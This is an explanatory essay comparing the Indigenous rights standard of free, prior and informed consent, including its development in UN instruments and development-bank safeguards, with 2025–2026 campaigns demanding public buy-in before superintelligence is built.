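# Free, prior and informed consent as a model for public consent to advanced AI

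## The consent standard and the technology it is compared with

Free, prior and informed consent is a standard of international human rights law under which an Indigenous people may accept or refuse a measure that affects it. Campaigners now argue that nobody should build superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) without strong public agreement. Whether superintelligence should need the kind of consent that Indigenous peoples may claim over a mine or a dam depends on what the standard requires, which is not fully settled.

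### Who holds the right, and why

Indigenous peoples are, roughly, people who descend from those who lived in a territory before colonisers or the present state took control of it, and who keep their own institutions and way of life. The United Nations has never adopted a formal definition. An International Labour Organization (ILO) report put their number at 476 million, according to a summary by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada.

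The fullest official account of why Indigenous peoples hold a right to consent is *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, an advisory body. It derives the standard from two older rights, self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination. Self-determination is a people's right to decide its own political status and development. Colonised nations claimed it in order to govern themselves and control their own resources, and the experts hold that it always included the freedom to refuse offers and projects. Freedom from racial discrimination is relevant because colonial powers used the Doctrine of Discovery and similar doctrines to take land on the theory that its inhabitants were inferior and could not own it. In 1997 the UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination called on states to make no decisions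 directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights without their informed consent, and to return land taken without it.

Much of the standard is therefore meant as a remedy. The Expert Mechanism lists its purposes as restoring control over land and resources, restoring cultural integrity (museums and others still hold human remains taken without consent) and correcting the imbalance of power between Indigenous peoples and states. The idea is also much older than the UN. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie, between the United States and the Sioux nations, and the 1876 Treaty No. 6, between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations, both referred to consent. Governments have often broken such treaties.

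The remedial part seems to apply poorly to a general public, since no shared history of conquest unites the electorate of a modern state. Self-determination looks more promising. Two general human rights treaties guarantee it to all peoples, and the Expert Mechanism maintains that Indigenous peoples hold no new rights here, only general ones adapted to their circumstances. But in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Declaration on Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007), Karen Pierce of the United Kingdom said that her country understood the Indigenous right to self-determination as new and separate from the one that all peoples have. Anyone who wants to use self-determination to extend the consent standard to everyone has to answer this objection.

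### The treaty and the declaration

Of the two instruments that matter most, only the Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention, No. 169, is legally binding. The ILO, the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted it in 1989, and it has been in force since September 1991. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* lists 24 parties, 14 of them in Latin America. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have not joined.

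A government that has ratified Convention 169 must consult the peoples concerned, through their representative institutions, whenever it considers laws or administrative measures that may affect them directly. It must do so in good faith and with the aim of reaching agreement or consent. This is consultation in the strict sense, meaning that the government must ask for and discuss people's views but may proceed if they refuse. Relocation is an exception because it requires free and informed consent, but a government that fails to get that consent may still proceed after following procedures set by national law, such as a public inquiry.

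The UN Expert Mechanism attributes this weakness to the convention's origins, in which self-determination was not necessarily central. It also thinks states, particularly in Latin America, have interpreted the convention too narrowly, and urges them to apply it in light of the later, stronger instrument.

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples grew out of a UN working group that took up the subject in 1982, after a study by José Martínez Cobo of discrimination against Indigenous peoples. States held up the draft for years over self-determination and the control of natural resources. The General Assembly adopted it on 13 September 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. (The UN's page on the Declaration gives both 143 and 144 as the number of votes in favour.) Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, but all four now support it. Bangladesh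 abstained, in part because the text does not define "indigenous people".

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a General Assembly resolution and does not itself bind states as a treaty does. Australia's representative, Robert Hill, said during the debate that it had only political and moral force and that nobody could cite it as evidence that customary international law was evolving. Experts reply that the Declaration elaborates rights already contained in binding treaties. The Supreme Court of Belize also gave it more weight than Hill did, referring expressly to article 32 in a 2014 judgment that held the government had acted unlawfully in granting concessions without prior consent.

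The requirement of consent appears in six articles of *The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (reprinted by the Department of Justice Canada, 2020), with important differences in wording.

- Under article 10, nobody may relocate an Indigenous people from its land without its consent. There must also be an agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, an option to return.
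- Under article 29, states must take effective measures to ensure that nobody stores or disposes of hazardous materials on Indigenous land without consent.
- Under article 19, states must consult and cooperate in good faith with the peoples concerned "in order to obtain" their consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them.
- Under article 32, states have the same duty before they approve any project affecting Indigenous lands or resources, particularly mining, water and similar projects.
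- Under article 11, states must provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property that others took without consent.
- Under article 28, peoples have a right to redress for land that others took, used or damaged without consent. This can mean restitution or, failing that, fair compensation.

Relocation and hazardous waste disposal require consent. For laws and for projects such as mines, the state must consult with the aim of obtaining consent, but the text doesn't specify what follows if it tries honestly and fails. Most of the disputes concern these laws and projects. The Expert Mechanism fills part of the gap by holding that a state needs consent whenever a measure is likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives, land or resources. Lawyers call this the sliding scale, because the duty to obtain consent grows stronger as the effect on a people's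 rights grows. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did much to develop it.

The experts add that a measure can "affect" Indigenous peoples within the meaning of the Declaration even if it also affects everyone else. It may affect them in ways that others do not experience, and the assessment has to start from the perspective of the people concerned. This matters for any technology with worldwide effects, because a state could need a particular Indigenous people's consent for something it does to the whole country.

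### The four elements

Each word of the standard has its own meaning. The definitions below are the UN Expert Mechanism's unless another source is named.

For consent to be **free**, the people must face no intimidation, coercion, manipulation or harassment, and the state may not restrict the people's access to existing services or rights during the process. The people chooses its own representatives under its own laws and customs, and helps to set the methods, timetable and place. It should never feel compelled to take part or to continue. Many real consultations would fail this test. Between 1975 and 2015, First Nations in Canada signed formal agreements about 198 mining projects, some of them over mines that they did not want and believed they could not stop. Such signatures are weak evidence of what the signatories would have chosen.

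Interference can also be subtler than coercion. Amnesty International's *Comment on the Draft Study on Free, Prior and Informed Consent* (2018) describes how states and others create the appearance of disagreement within a people by approaching members one by one, winning some over with threats or promised advantages, and encouraging them to challenge the legitimate leaders. A government that has done this can then claim that it does not know whom to ask for consent.

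**Prior** means before any decision that allows the proposal to proceed, and preferably while it is still being conceived and designed. This may be long before work starts on the ground. The people must also have time to absorb the information and decide in its own way. A Kenyan case raised by Amnesty International shows how a government can claim to respect this requirement without meeting it. The government planned a conservation and climate project over several areas and proposed to consult each community when work began locally. By then it had already settled the crucial details, including the model of conservation. Amnesty suggested seeking consent to the design nationally, from all the affected peoples, and then seeking consent to the local activities from each people separately.

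**Informed** consent requires the proponent to disclose the nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope of the project; the reasons for it; the areas it will affect; its social, environmental and cultural impacts; the compensation or share of benefits on offer; and all the potential harms. The information must be objective, accurate, and in a language and form that the people understands. The people should also have resources for its own institutions and access to independent technical advice, since a community that depends on the mining company's engineers cannot easily check what they say. These requirements assume that somebody knows the likely harms. The designers of a dam can usually say how much land the water will cover, but it is much less certain that the developers of a superintelligence could give a comparable account.

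**Consent** is an explicit statement of agreement, valid only if it is free, prior and informed. It belongs to the people as a whole. None of the articles on consent refers to individuals, and the experts argue that to "individualize" the right would frustrate its purpose, which is to protect a collective against absorption and dispossession. A company therefore cannot obtain consent by signing up individual households, and one member cannot withhold it for everyone. Each people chooses its own decision process, and the experts encourage it to state that process and the threshold for agreement at the start. The standard does not make a simple majority the rule. The experts expect each people to hear from women, young people and people with disabilities, and they acknowledge that legitimate representatives can be hard to identify where colonial rule has broken a people's institutions.

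The people must be able to agree to each relevant aspect of a project. A general statement that ignores the phases of development or the project's entire scope does not meet the standard. The agreement should normally be in writing, and it must provide for review and renewal because consent must be "ongoing". The UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for companies, adds in its guide for businesses that peoples may revoke their consent in some circumstances.

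Refusal also has several meanings. A people may judge that the proposal is against its interests. It may withhold consent temporarily because the process was defective, and ask for changes or propose its own plan. It may simply distrust a government that does not recognise its land rights. For peoples who live in voluntary isolation, avoiding contact can itself express refusal. In the experts' view, a state must not treat attendance as agreement. They were uneasy about the Sara case, in which the Norwegian Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of a state decision to which that parliament had not consented. Using participation against a people in this way gives it good reason to stay away.

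### The dispute over a veto

The governments that voted against the Declaration in 2007 feared that a refusal of consent would stop a project. According to the United Nations record of the debate, Hill said that Australia could not accept a right for one sub-group of the population to veto the legitimate decisions of a democratic government. John McNee of Canada said that a complete veto over legislation was fundamentally incompatible with his country's parliamentary system. Rosemary Banks of New Zealand read articles 19 and 32 as granting a right of veto and objected that it implied different classes of citizenship. Colombia abstained partly because of the same two articles.

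The objection is strained as a reading of the text, because a duty to consult in order to obtain consent is not, on its face, a duty to obtain it. It has more force as a point about democracy, because it concerns a minority's power over a parliament that the majority elected. For superintelligence, the objection would seem to lapse if a whole electorate decided, since no sub-group would be privileged. It would return if one people or one country could refuse on behalf of all the rest.

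Indigenous leaders answered the charge of privilege more directly than the question of a veto. Les Malezer, who chaired the Global Indigenous Caucus, said that the Declaration contained no new human rights, only rights that the UN system had already approved and that Indigenous peoples had been denied. Victoria Tauli-Corpuz, then chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, insisted that governments read the text as a whole and together with existing international law, and warned them against minimising it. Neither uses the word "veto" in the UN's summary of their remarks. Governments had feared a veto, but Indigenous peoples have since told the UN Expert Mechanism about "manufactured" consent, limits that states place on consultation, and fatigue with the process. In at least ten countries they have responded by writing their own protocols, which set out how, when, why and whom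 a state must consult.

UN experts prefer to avoid the word "veto". James Anaya, then the Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples (an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council), argued in his *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples* (2009) that nobody should frame the discussion in terms of whether these peoples hold a veto. A later *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples* describes consultation and consent as safeguards. The Expert Mechanism says that arguments about a veto undermine the legitimacy of the standard. It also says, in strangely mild terms for a right, that a refusal "is expected to convince" the other party not to take the risk of proceeding.

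The experts go on to set much stronger requirements. They say that a state that proceeds after a refusal enters "a legal grey area", where it can be challenged in court and bears the burden of proof. Under article 46 of the Declaration, any limit on the rights must be non-discriminatory and strictly necessary, either to secure the rights of others or to meet "the just and most compelling requirements of a democratic society". Anaya, writing with Sergio Puig, excluded mere commercial purpose, private gain and raising revenue as valid reasons, which would rule out the usual justification for most mines. Domestic courts can be nearly as strict. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a government may override a refusal only if it has fulfilled its duties to the people, including the duty to consult. Its objective must also be compelling for both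 the Indigenous community and the wider public, and its actions must be necessary and proportionate and must not substantially deprive future generations of the benefit of the land.

The consent standard requires more than consultation. It resembles a veto with narrow exceptions, and the state has to prove that an exception applies. Enforcement is its weak point because the Declaration creates no court, so the force of a refusal depends on domestic judges, regional courts and lenders.

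### The stages of an AI system

Because consent has to come early and cover each phase, a comparison with AI requires defining the phases of AI development. A training run is the computation in which an AI model acquires its abilities, before anyone can use it. Internal use is the developer's own use of the finished model before release, for example to write software or help with research on the next model. Release is when the developer lets people outside the company use the model, either through an online service or by downloading a copy to run on their own machines. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so a program that surpassed every mathematician but could do little else would not qualify.

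## The call for public agreement before superintelligence is built

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned since 2014 against extreme risks from technology, launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. In a single sentence, its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and be able to control it, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". A short preamble gives their reasons, ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

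The demand for buy-in rests on a complaint in the launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's website dates to March 2026. Hardin (2026) writes there that technology companies are pursuing a potentially dangerous technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent". Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said more bluntly, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The release also describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, whereas the Statement says "essentially all". Under the release's looser definition, the ban would cover considerably weaker systems.

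The signatories, who agree on little else, include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI scientists, as well as the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and several evangelical leaders. Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition" and omits public buy-in.

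The Future of Life Institute claimed more than 15,000 signatures on launch day. The Statement's page has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, apparently the latest count. Only supporters sign, so even a very large total is weak evidence of what a population thinks.

### The poll

The institute polled 2,000 adults in the United States, though it referred to them as "humanity". The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed them online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), reaching them by text message and through a survey panel. The firm weighted the sample to match the national population and puts the margin of error at 2.2 percentage points.

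Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", the poll's term for roughly what the Statement means by superintelligence. They were told that companies including Meta and OpenAI intend to build it, that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. When they rated reasons for and against developing it, 67% thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to do so, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

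Newspapers, including Fortune (2025), reported that 64% agreed nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable. That figure combines two different opinions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives donations from the institute, reports that 30% think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it once developers have confirmed that they can control it and make it safe.

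At the other end, 5% want development as quickly as possible, a position the institute equates with the status quo. Max Tegmark, its president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the opposition, because the 95% includes people who have no clear view or are content for companies to proceed through normal business processes. The pollster counts 16% of adults as "bought in", because they favour either normal business processes or maximum speed, and another 16% as ambiguous.

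These numbers also give some idea of how hard "strong public buy-in" would be to achieve. Suppose that scientists did reach a consensus on safety and that all of the 34% who were waiting for it then agreed. Together with the 16% who are already bought in, they would make up half of American adults. Winning over everyone in the ambiguous group would bring the total to about two-thirds, with 30% still opposed on principle. (This is arithmetic on the published figures. The pollster did not ask how people would vote after a scientific consensus.)

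The poll is good evidence of unease but weaker evidence of anything like consent, because a campaigning organisation published it alongside its own demand and respondents had only a few paragraphs to go on. The unease does not seem to come from ignorance. The pollster tested respondents on what current AI can do, and 79% of high scorers saw extinction as a good reason not to proceed, compared with 48% of low scorers. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute instead stresses that 73% support slow and heavily regulated development and only 12% oppose strong regulation.

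When the pollster asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators ranked highest, followed by independent scientific organisations and then the companies. Many Americans might therefore be happy to let experts and officials decide for them. That would mean agreeing to who makes the decision, which is different from agreeing to superintelligence.

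### Whether anybody has to ask

Two months before the Statement appeared, Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, offered an argument for why developers should need permission, something a poll can't explain. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so no sane person would say yes.

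Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. The passengers know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable estimates of the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. The stakes are far larger in Altman's case, since the product might do great good but eight billion lives are at risk instead of four. The driver also asked the passengers, while Altman did not ask the people he might put at risk. Häggström thinks that each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

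The comparison is weakest on the benefits, because the passengers would gain only five minutes, while an AI that cured major diseases would save many lives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. But Aaronson and Häggström disagree about what the passengers should answer, and even a passenger who would gladly jump can object to a driver who doesn't ask. Doctors do treat unconscious patients in danger without their consent, but the public is able to answer.

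Häggström also warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each release separately. If every new model from every company carried a 2% risk of extinction, the cumulative risk would pass 50% at the 35th release. A public that had accepted the risk of one model would not have accepted the risk of the whole series. The consent standard similarly requires agreement to be ongoing and to cover each phase of a project.

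Häggström doubts that informed consent in medicine, the obvious model for permission, can be scaled up. If each person could veto a project, no project that affected many people would go ahead. If they could not, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, the term "informed consent" would be inappropriate. Häggström concludes that AI companies need collective consent with democratic legitimacy. He thinks they need it even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, because success would transform the labour market and most of society. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters who understood it, and he saw neither in August 2025.

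Free, prior and informed consent is already a collective standard, but an Indigenous people usually has its own institutions for deciding whether to consent. Humanity as a whole has no comparable institutions, and a national electorate can decide only for itself.

### Whether people have already agreed

Some defenders of the AI industry say the public has already consented by using its products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users two months after its launch, and nobody forced them to sign up. Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, disputed this argument in a 2024 essay on whether AI companies need permission. She argued that many users' consent is not informed because they know little about the technology's downsides, such as the energy it consumes. Many also feel they have to use it or fall behind at work, as she does with the social network X. She added that a person who likes a chatbot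 that writes shopping lists has not agreed to a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

Samuel's point about pressure at work is too broad, since people adopt email and spreadsheets for the same reason and few would say they never consented to them. The distinction between a product and the project behind it is much stronger, and it matches the consent standard's rule that a people must be able to agree to each relevant aspect of a proposal. Samuel does not mention the problem of timing. Customers can use a model only after the company has trained it, so their use can't be prior consent to that model, though it might count as encouragement to build the next one.

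A more general version of the argument relies on markets. Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor at the University of Johannesburg, describes it in a February 2026 *Crossed Wires* column in Daily Maverick. In this view, companies make products, buyers decide whether they are worth the price, and governments occasionally step in to ban poisons or child labour. Sidley replies that regulators could act in those cases because they could measure the harm, whereas an AI system's influence on what people believe is hard to trace. A simpler reply is that markets reflect only buyers' choices, and the risk from superintelligence would also fall on people who never bought anything.

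Sidley wants a vote, though he admits that voters may lack information, that China may not wait, and that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". Samuel's essay contains a possible answer to doubts about voters' competence. She quotes Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, who would ask voters which direction they want society to go but would not take the details of policy from them. Whether anyone should build superintelligence seems to be a question about direction.

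A harder objection is that democracies already have a method of consent in elections. If voters dislike what OpenAI is doing, their representatives can legislate, and a separate requirement of public buy-in would let a survey or a street campaign overrule them. Australia and Canada made a similar complaint in 2007 about the Declaration and the authority of parliaments. Samuel's own precedents arguably support the objection. She cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that the world has sought democratic input on its most dangerous technologies, but governments negotiated both treaties.

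However, representatives may never decide the matter, and a legislature's silence is poor evidence that the public agrees. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that Congress lacks both the technical capacity and the public trust to determine the values of powerful AI models. He would instead have a hundred randomly selected citizens train for three months and then choose three "constitutions", the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one of them. Unlike the Statement, this proposal includes a specific procedure and a way to inform the people taking part. But the citizens could not refuse the technology, and a company willing to forgo the contracts could ignore their choices.

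### Whether the demand makes sense

Other critics think the Statement asks for the wrong thing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, collected several of their objections in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, giving most space to the policy analyst Dean Ball. Ball argues that only a global organisation with essentially unchecked power could enforce the prohibition, and that such an organisation would be worse than the risk. He would have stayed silent if the signatories had simply opposed superintelligence for ever, but he objects to the "until" clause because he can't see how researchers could show that the technology was safe if nobody may work on it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

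Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander likewise defended stating a value first and working out the policy later. This is a fair defence of a petition, but it does not answer Ball's objection. If a ban needs a powerful enforcer, the public would also have to consider whether it consents to that enforcer, which the Statement does not address.

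James O'Sullivan, a writer and lecturer at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay of December 2025, that talk of superintelligence serves the companies that claim to be building it. Warnings of extinction, he says, make their executives look indispensable, draw regulators away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers, and make public deliberation look like a luxury. The last point supports the Statement's buy-in condition as much as it challenges the Statement's premise. O'Sullivan says that citizens should debate even the pursuit of human-level AI, and he offers as one model the Indigenous organisations that treat data as a collective resource subject to collective consent.

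### Demands and official replies in 2026

Later appeals have mostly asked governments to slow AI down, and few say how the public would agree to anything. On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter addressed to the US government. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. These insiders turned to the state for restraint, which fits the view that elected governments speak for the public.

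World leaders at the United Nations called in September for more caution in the AI race. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their words on pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* summarises. The accord contains four voluntary commitments: internal controls on models, a team to oversee the controls, outside assessments, and a board committee to receive the reports. None of these lets the public decide. The accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

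In October more than sixty online video creators started a campaign whose pledge, in Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving, and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should ban it. The same month at least 80 researchers, executives and academics, including Tegmark, called Anthropic reckless just before its stock market listing. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Tegmark urged investors to think twice before risking the lives of people they love.

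*We Did Not Consent* (St Haus, 2025), a petition that an individual posted two days before the Statement's launch, makes the most specific demand for a procedure. It proposes a global council with the power to authorise or halt projects, as well as citizen juries and "referendum-style processes". The petition is weak evidence of public opinion, but it shows how much the Statement's wording leaves out.

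### The Statement and the four elements

The table sets out what the Statement's signatories ask for on four questions that anyone seeking consent would have to answer.

| Question | What the signatories ask for | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees? | The public, in addition to scientists | Which country's public, or every country's, and how large a share counts as "strong" |
| By what procedure? | Nothing specific | Whether a poll, an election, a referendum or a citizens' jury would do, and who would judge the result |
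| When? | Before the prohibition ends | At what point ordinary AI research becomes development of superintelligence |
| Can the public withdraw its agreement? | Nothing specific | Whether a later loss of support would restore the prohibition |

Of the elements of the consent standard, the Statement comes closest to meeting "prior". Its ban covers development as well as release, so a company could not build the system first and seek approval afterwards. Somebody would have to decide which training runs might produce a superintelligence. Mowshowitz reads the text as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of one, which is sensible but hard to enforce. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that tries to set a firmer limit.

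The scientific condition would help make consent **informed**, because a public that knew of a broad consensus on safety would be much better placed to judge than the poll's respondents were. But the two conditions have no stated order, so the public could in principle agree before the scientists did. The UN Expert Mechanism also expects a proponent to disclose more than safety information. The public would need to know about reversibility, the effects on work and political power, and who would benefit.

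The Statement doesn't address whether agreement is **free**. That is a serious omission, because "buy-in" can be won by salesmanship. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls colleagues there saying that "we need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly matches humans across the board) or people would not let the company build it. This is one man's recollection, but the strategy is plausible, and a company with a popular chatbot has unusual means of carrying it out. Fatalism is also a problem. In the institute's poll, 67% of adults expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and people who believe they can't stop a project may accept terms they would otherwise refuse, as some First Nations did with Canadian mines.

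The Statement does not require an explicit act of consent, so a run of favourable polls might satisfy it. But it gives a refusal more force than article 32 of the Declaration, which does not settle what effect a refusal has. Under the Statement, the prohibition continues if the public refuses or is never asked.

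## Development banks: from consulting Indigenous peoples to needing their consent

Turning "strong public buy-in" into a working rule requires deciding whose agreement counts and who may certify it. Development banks, which are owned by governments and lend mainly for projects in poorer countries, have been working on those questions for Indigenous peoples since 1982. Their safeguard policies (the social and environmental conditions attached to loans and investments) are not laws. But a bank can withhold its money, which gives a refusal of consent a practical force that the UN Declaration lacks on its own. The World Bank lends to governments. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), part of the same group, invests in private companies, and many other lenders have copied its rules.

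### How consultation became consent

The World Bank adopted its first policy on tribal peoples in 1982, amid criticism of its lending for projects on tribal lands, notably in the Brazilian Amazon. The policy covered relatively isolated tribal groups and ruled out projects on their territories without adequate safeguards. Bank staff, not the tribes, judged whether the safeguards were adequate. A 1991 directive covered a much wider range of Indigenous peoples and called for their "informed participation", which the borrower had to set out in a development plan. Under the directive, Indigenous peoples could influence a project but could not stop it.

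Even these weaker rules were hard to enforce. In 1992 an independent review commissioned by the Bank found that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and tribal people in the Sardar Sarovar dam project in India. The next year the Bank created the Inspection Panel, so that people harmed by its projects could complain to a body outside its management.

The demand for consent reached the Bank's leadership through the Extractive Industries Review. Campaigners had been pressing the Bank to stop financing oil, gas and mining, and its president, James Wolfensohn, asked Emil Salim, a former environment minister of Indonesia, to lead the review. Salim's final report of December 2003, *Striking a Better Balance*, recommended that such projects should need the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous peoples and of other affected communities. Including other communities was the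 more radical proposal, because it would have given non-Indigenous people the same power to refuse.

The Bank's management replied in 2004 that it would require free, prior and informed *consultation*, rather than consent, leading to broad support among the affected communities. It refused to grant individuals or groups a veto, citing governments' authority over their own natural resources. Over the objections of Indigenous organisations, the Bank included this requirement in its 2005 policy on Indigenous peoples, which allowed it to finance a project only if consultation produced "broad community support".

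That test had some force, since the Bank was supposed to refuse finance where support was missing. But it had no threshold, the community did not have to sign anything, and Bank officials decided whether the support existed. The Statement's demand for public buy-in has the same gaps. The IFC adopted a similar test in 2006, in its first Performance Standards for companies. It described broad community support as a collection of expressions of support from individuals or their recognised representatives, which could exist even if some people objected. For the most serious effects, such as relocation, the company also had to negotiate in good faith and document a successful outcome, which was close to requiring consent without using the word.

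The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples made it harder for lenders to avoid the word "consent". The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development began requiring consent in 2008. The Asian Development Bank adopted the term in 2009 but defined it as an expression of broad community support, so the new term kept the old meaning. In standards that took effect on 1 January 2012, the IFC replaced consultation with consent for the most serious cases.

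The World Bank was slower because its borrowers are governments, and some of them resisted. A 2014 draft required consent but would also have let a government ask to opt out where the standard might inflame ethnic conflict. Indigenous organisations attacked the clause and the Bank dropped it. Several African governments also disliked the term "Indigenous peoples", so the current standard, adopted in 2016 and in force since October 2018, offers the alternative "Sub-Saharan African Historically Underserved Traditional Local Communities". Under this standard the Bank itself must confirm that consent exists. If it cannot, it stops work on the parts of the project that affect the people concerned. The rest may go ahead if it does not harm them.

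### How Performance Standard 7 works

IFC (2012) set eight standards for the companies it finances, and the seventh covers Indigenous peoples. A company begins by identifying every Indigenous community that its project may affect. A group qualifies if it has these characteristics in varying degrees: its members identify themselves as Indigenous and others recognise this, they have a collective attachment to ancestral territory, they keep their own customary institutions, and they speak a distinct language. The list does not include recognition by the host government.

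The client must consult all of these communities, both directly and through bodies such as councils of elders, and give them enough time to decide in their own way. It needs their consent in four circumstances.

- The project would occupy land that the people traditionally owns or customarily uses, or would commercially develop resources there, and the client can expect adverse impacts. The people does not need legal title.
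- The project would unavoidably relocate the people from land that it holds communally.
- The project would have significant and unavoidable impacts on cultural heritage that is essential to the people's identity or spiritual life, such as a sacred grove or river.
- The client wants to make commercial use of the people's cultural heritage, including its knowledge, innovations or practices.

The text specifies only for relocation that the client "will not proceed with the project" without consent. In the other cases, the client "will obtain" consent. This should have the same effect, but the text doesn't state what happens if the people refuse.

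When any of these circumstances applies, the client must bring in external experts to help identify the risks and must negotiate with the community in good faith. It must then document the process that both sides accepted and provide evidence that they reached agreement. The IFC defines consent this way because, it says, no definition is universally accepted. The IFC does not define "free", "prior" or "informed" separately, so a client could meet the documentary requirement with a signed agreement reached under pressure or with poor information.

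Under the IFC's standard, consent can exist even when individuals or groups within the community explicitly disagree. In a footnote, the IFC asks clients to allow enough time for conclusions that most participants regard as legitimate. This differs from a majority vote, because a people might accept as legitimate a decision that its elders made alone. The UN Expert Mechanism leaves each people to decide what counts as agreement, whereas the IFC partly defines it.

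The standard does not name anyone to judge whether consent exists. In practice the client assembles the evidence and the IFC reviews it, under a separate policy that commits the IFC to check its clients' compliance through due diligence and supervision. A company that wants the money therefore makes the case to an institution that wants to invest. The community has a say through the agreement, but it does not certify to the IFC that the agreement is genuine. When the standard came out, the Forest Peoples Programme, a British campaign group, noticed a related gap in the IFC's guidance, which called for negotiating procedures acceptable to both sides but did not clearly leave room for a people to reject them.

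The IFC still applies the older test, broad community support, to projects likely to have significant adverse impacts on people who are not Indigenous. The group's rules therefore set different standards for Indigenous peoples and the general public, which is roughly what one would expect from the remedial argument for the consent standard.

### What NomoGaia counted

Other lenders have often copied the IFC's rules word for word, and the 105 banks that had joined the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for project finance, also committed to safeguards on consent. *FPIC at the IFC* (Salcito, 2020) used the IFC's public database of projects to examine how the IFC had applied its rules. Salcito wrote it for NomoGaia, a non-profit organisation that studies how investments affect human rights.

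The IFC had made more than 2,000 investments since 2012, many of them too low in risk for the Performance Standards to matter much. The standard on risk management applied to 956 projects and the one on Indigenous peoples to 47. Clients confirmed that Indigenous peoples were present in 28 of the 47 and absent in 15, and left two undetermined. (The audit does not account for the other two.) Salcito added one of the undetermined projects, a paper mill and plantation in Guangxi, China, because a forestry certifier had found Indigenous peoples there. This gave her 29 projects to review.

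The documents for 19 of the 29 projects showed at least one of the circumstances that require consent. The documents for the other ten did not show that anyone had checked for those circumstances. Only four projects had a documented negotiation with all the relevant Indigenous groups. In her follow-up a year later, *"Missing Peoples" at IFC*, Salcito (2021) counted one agreement that the IFC had publicly documented.

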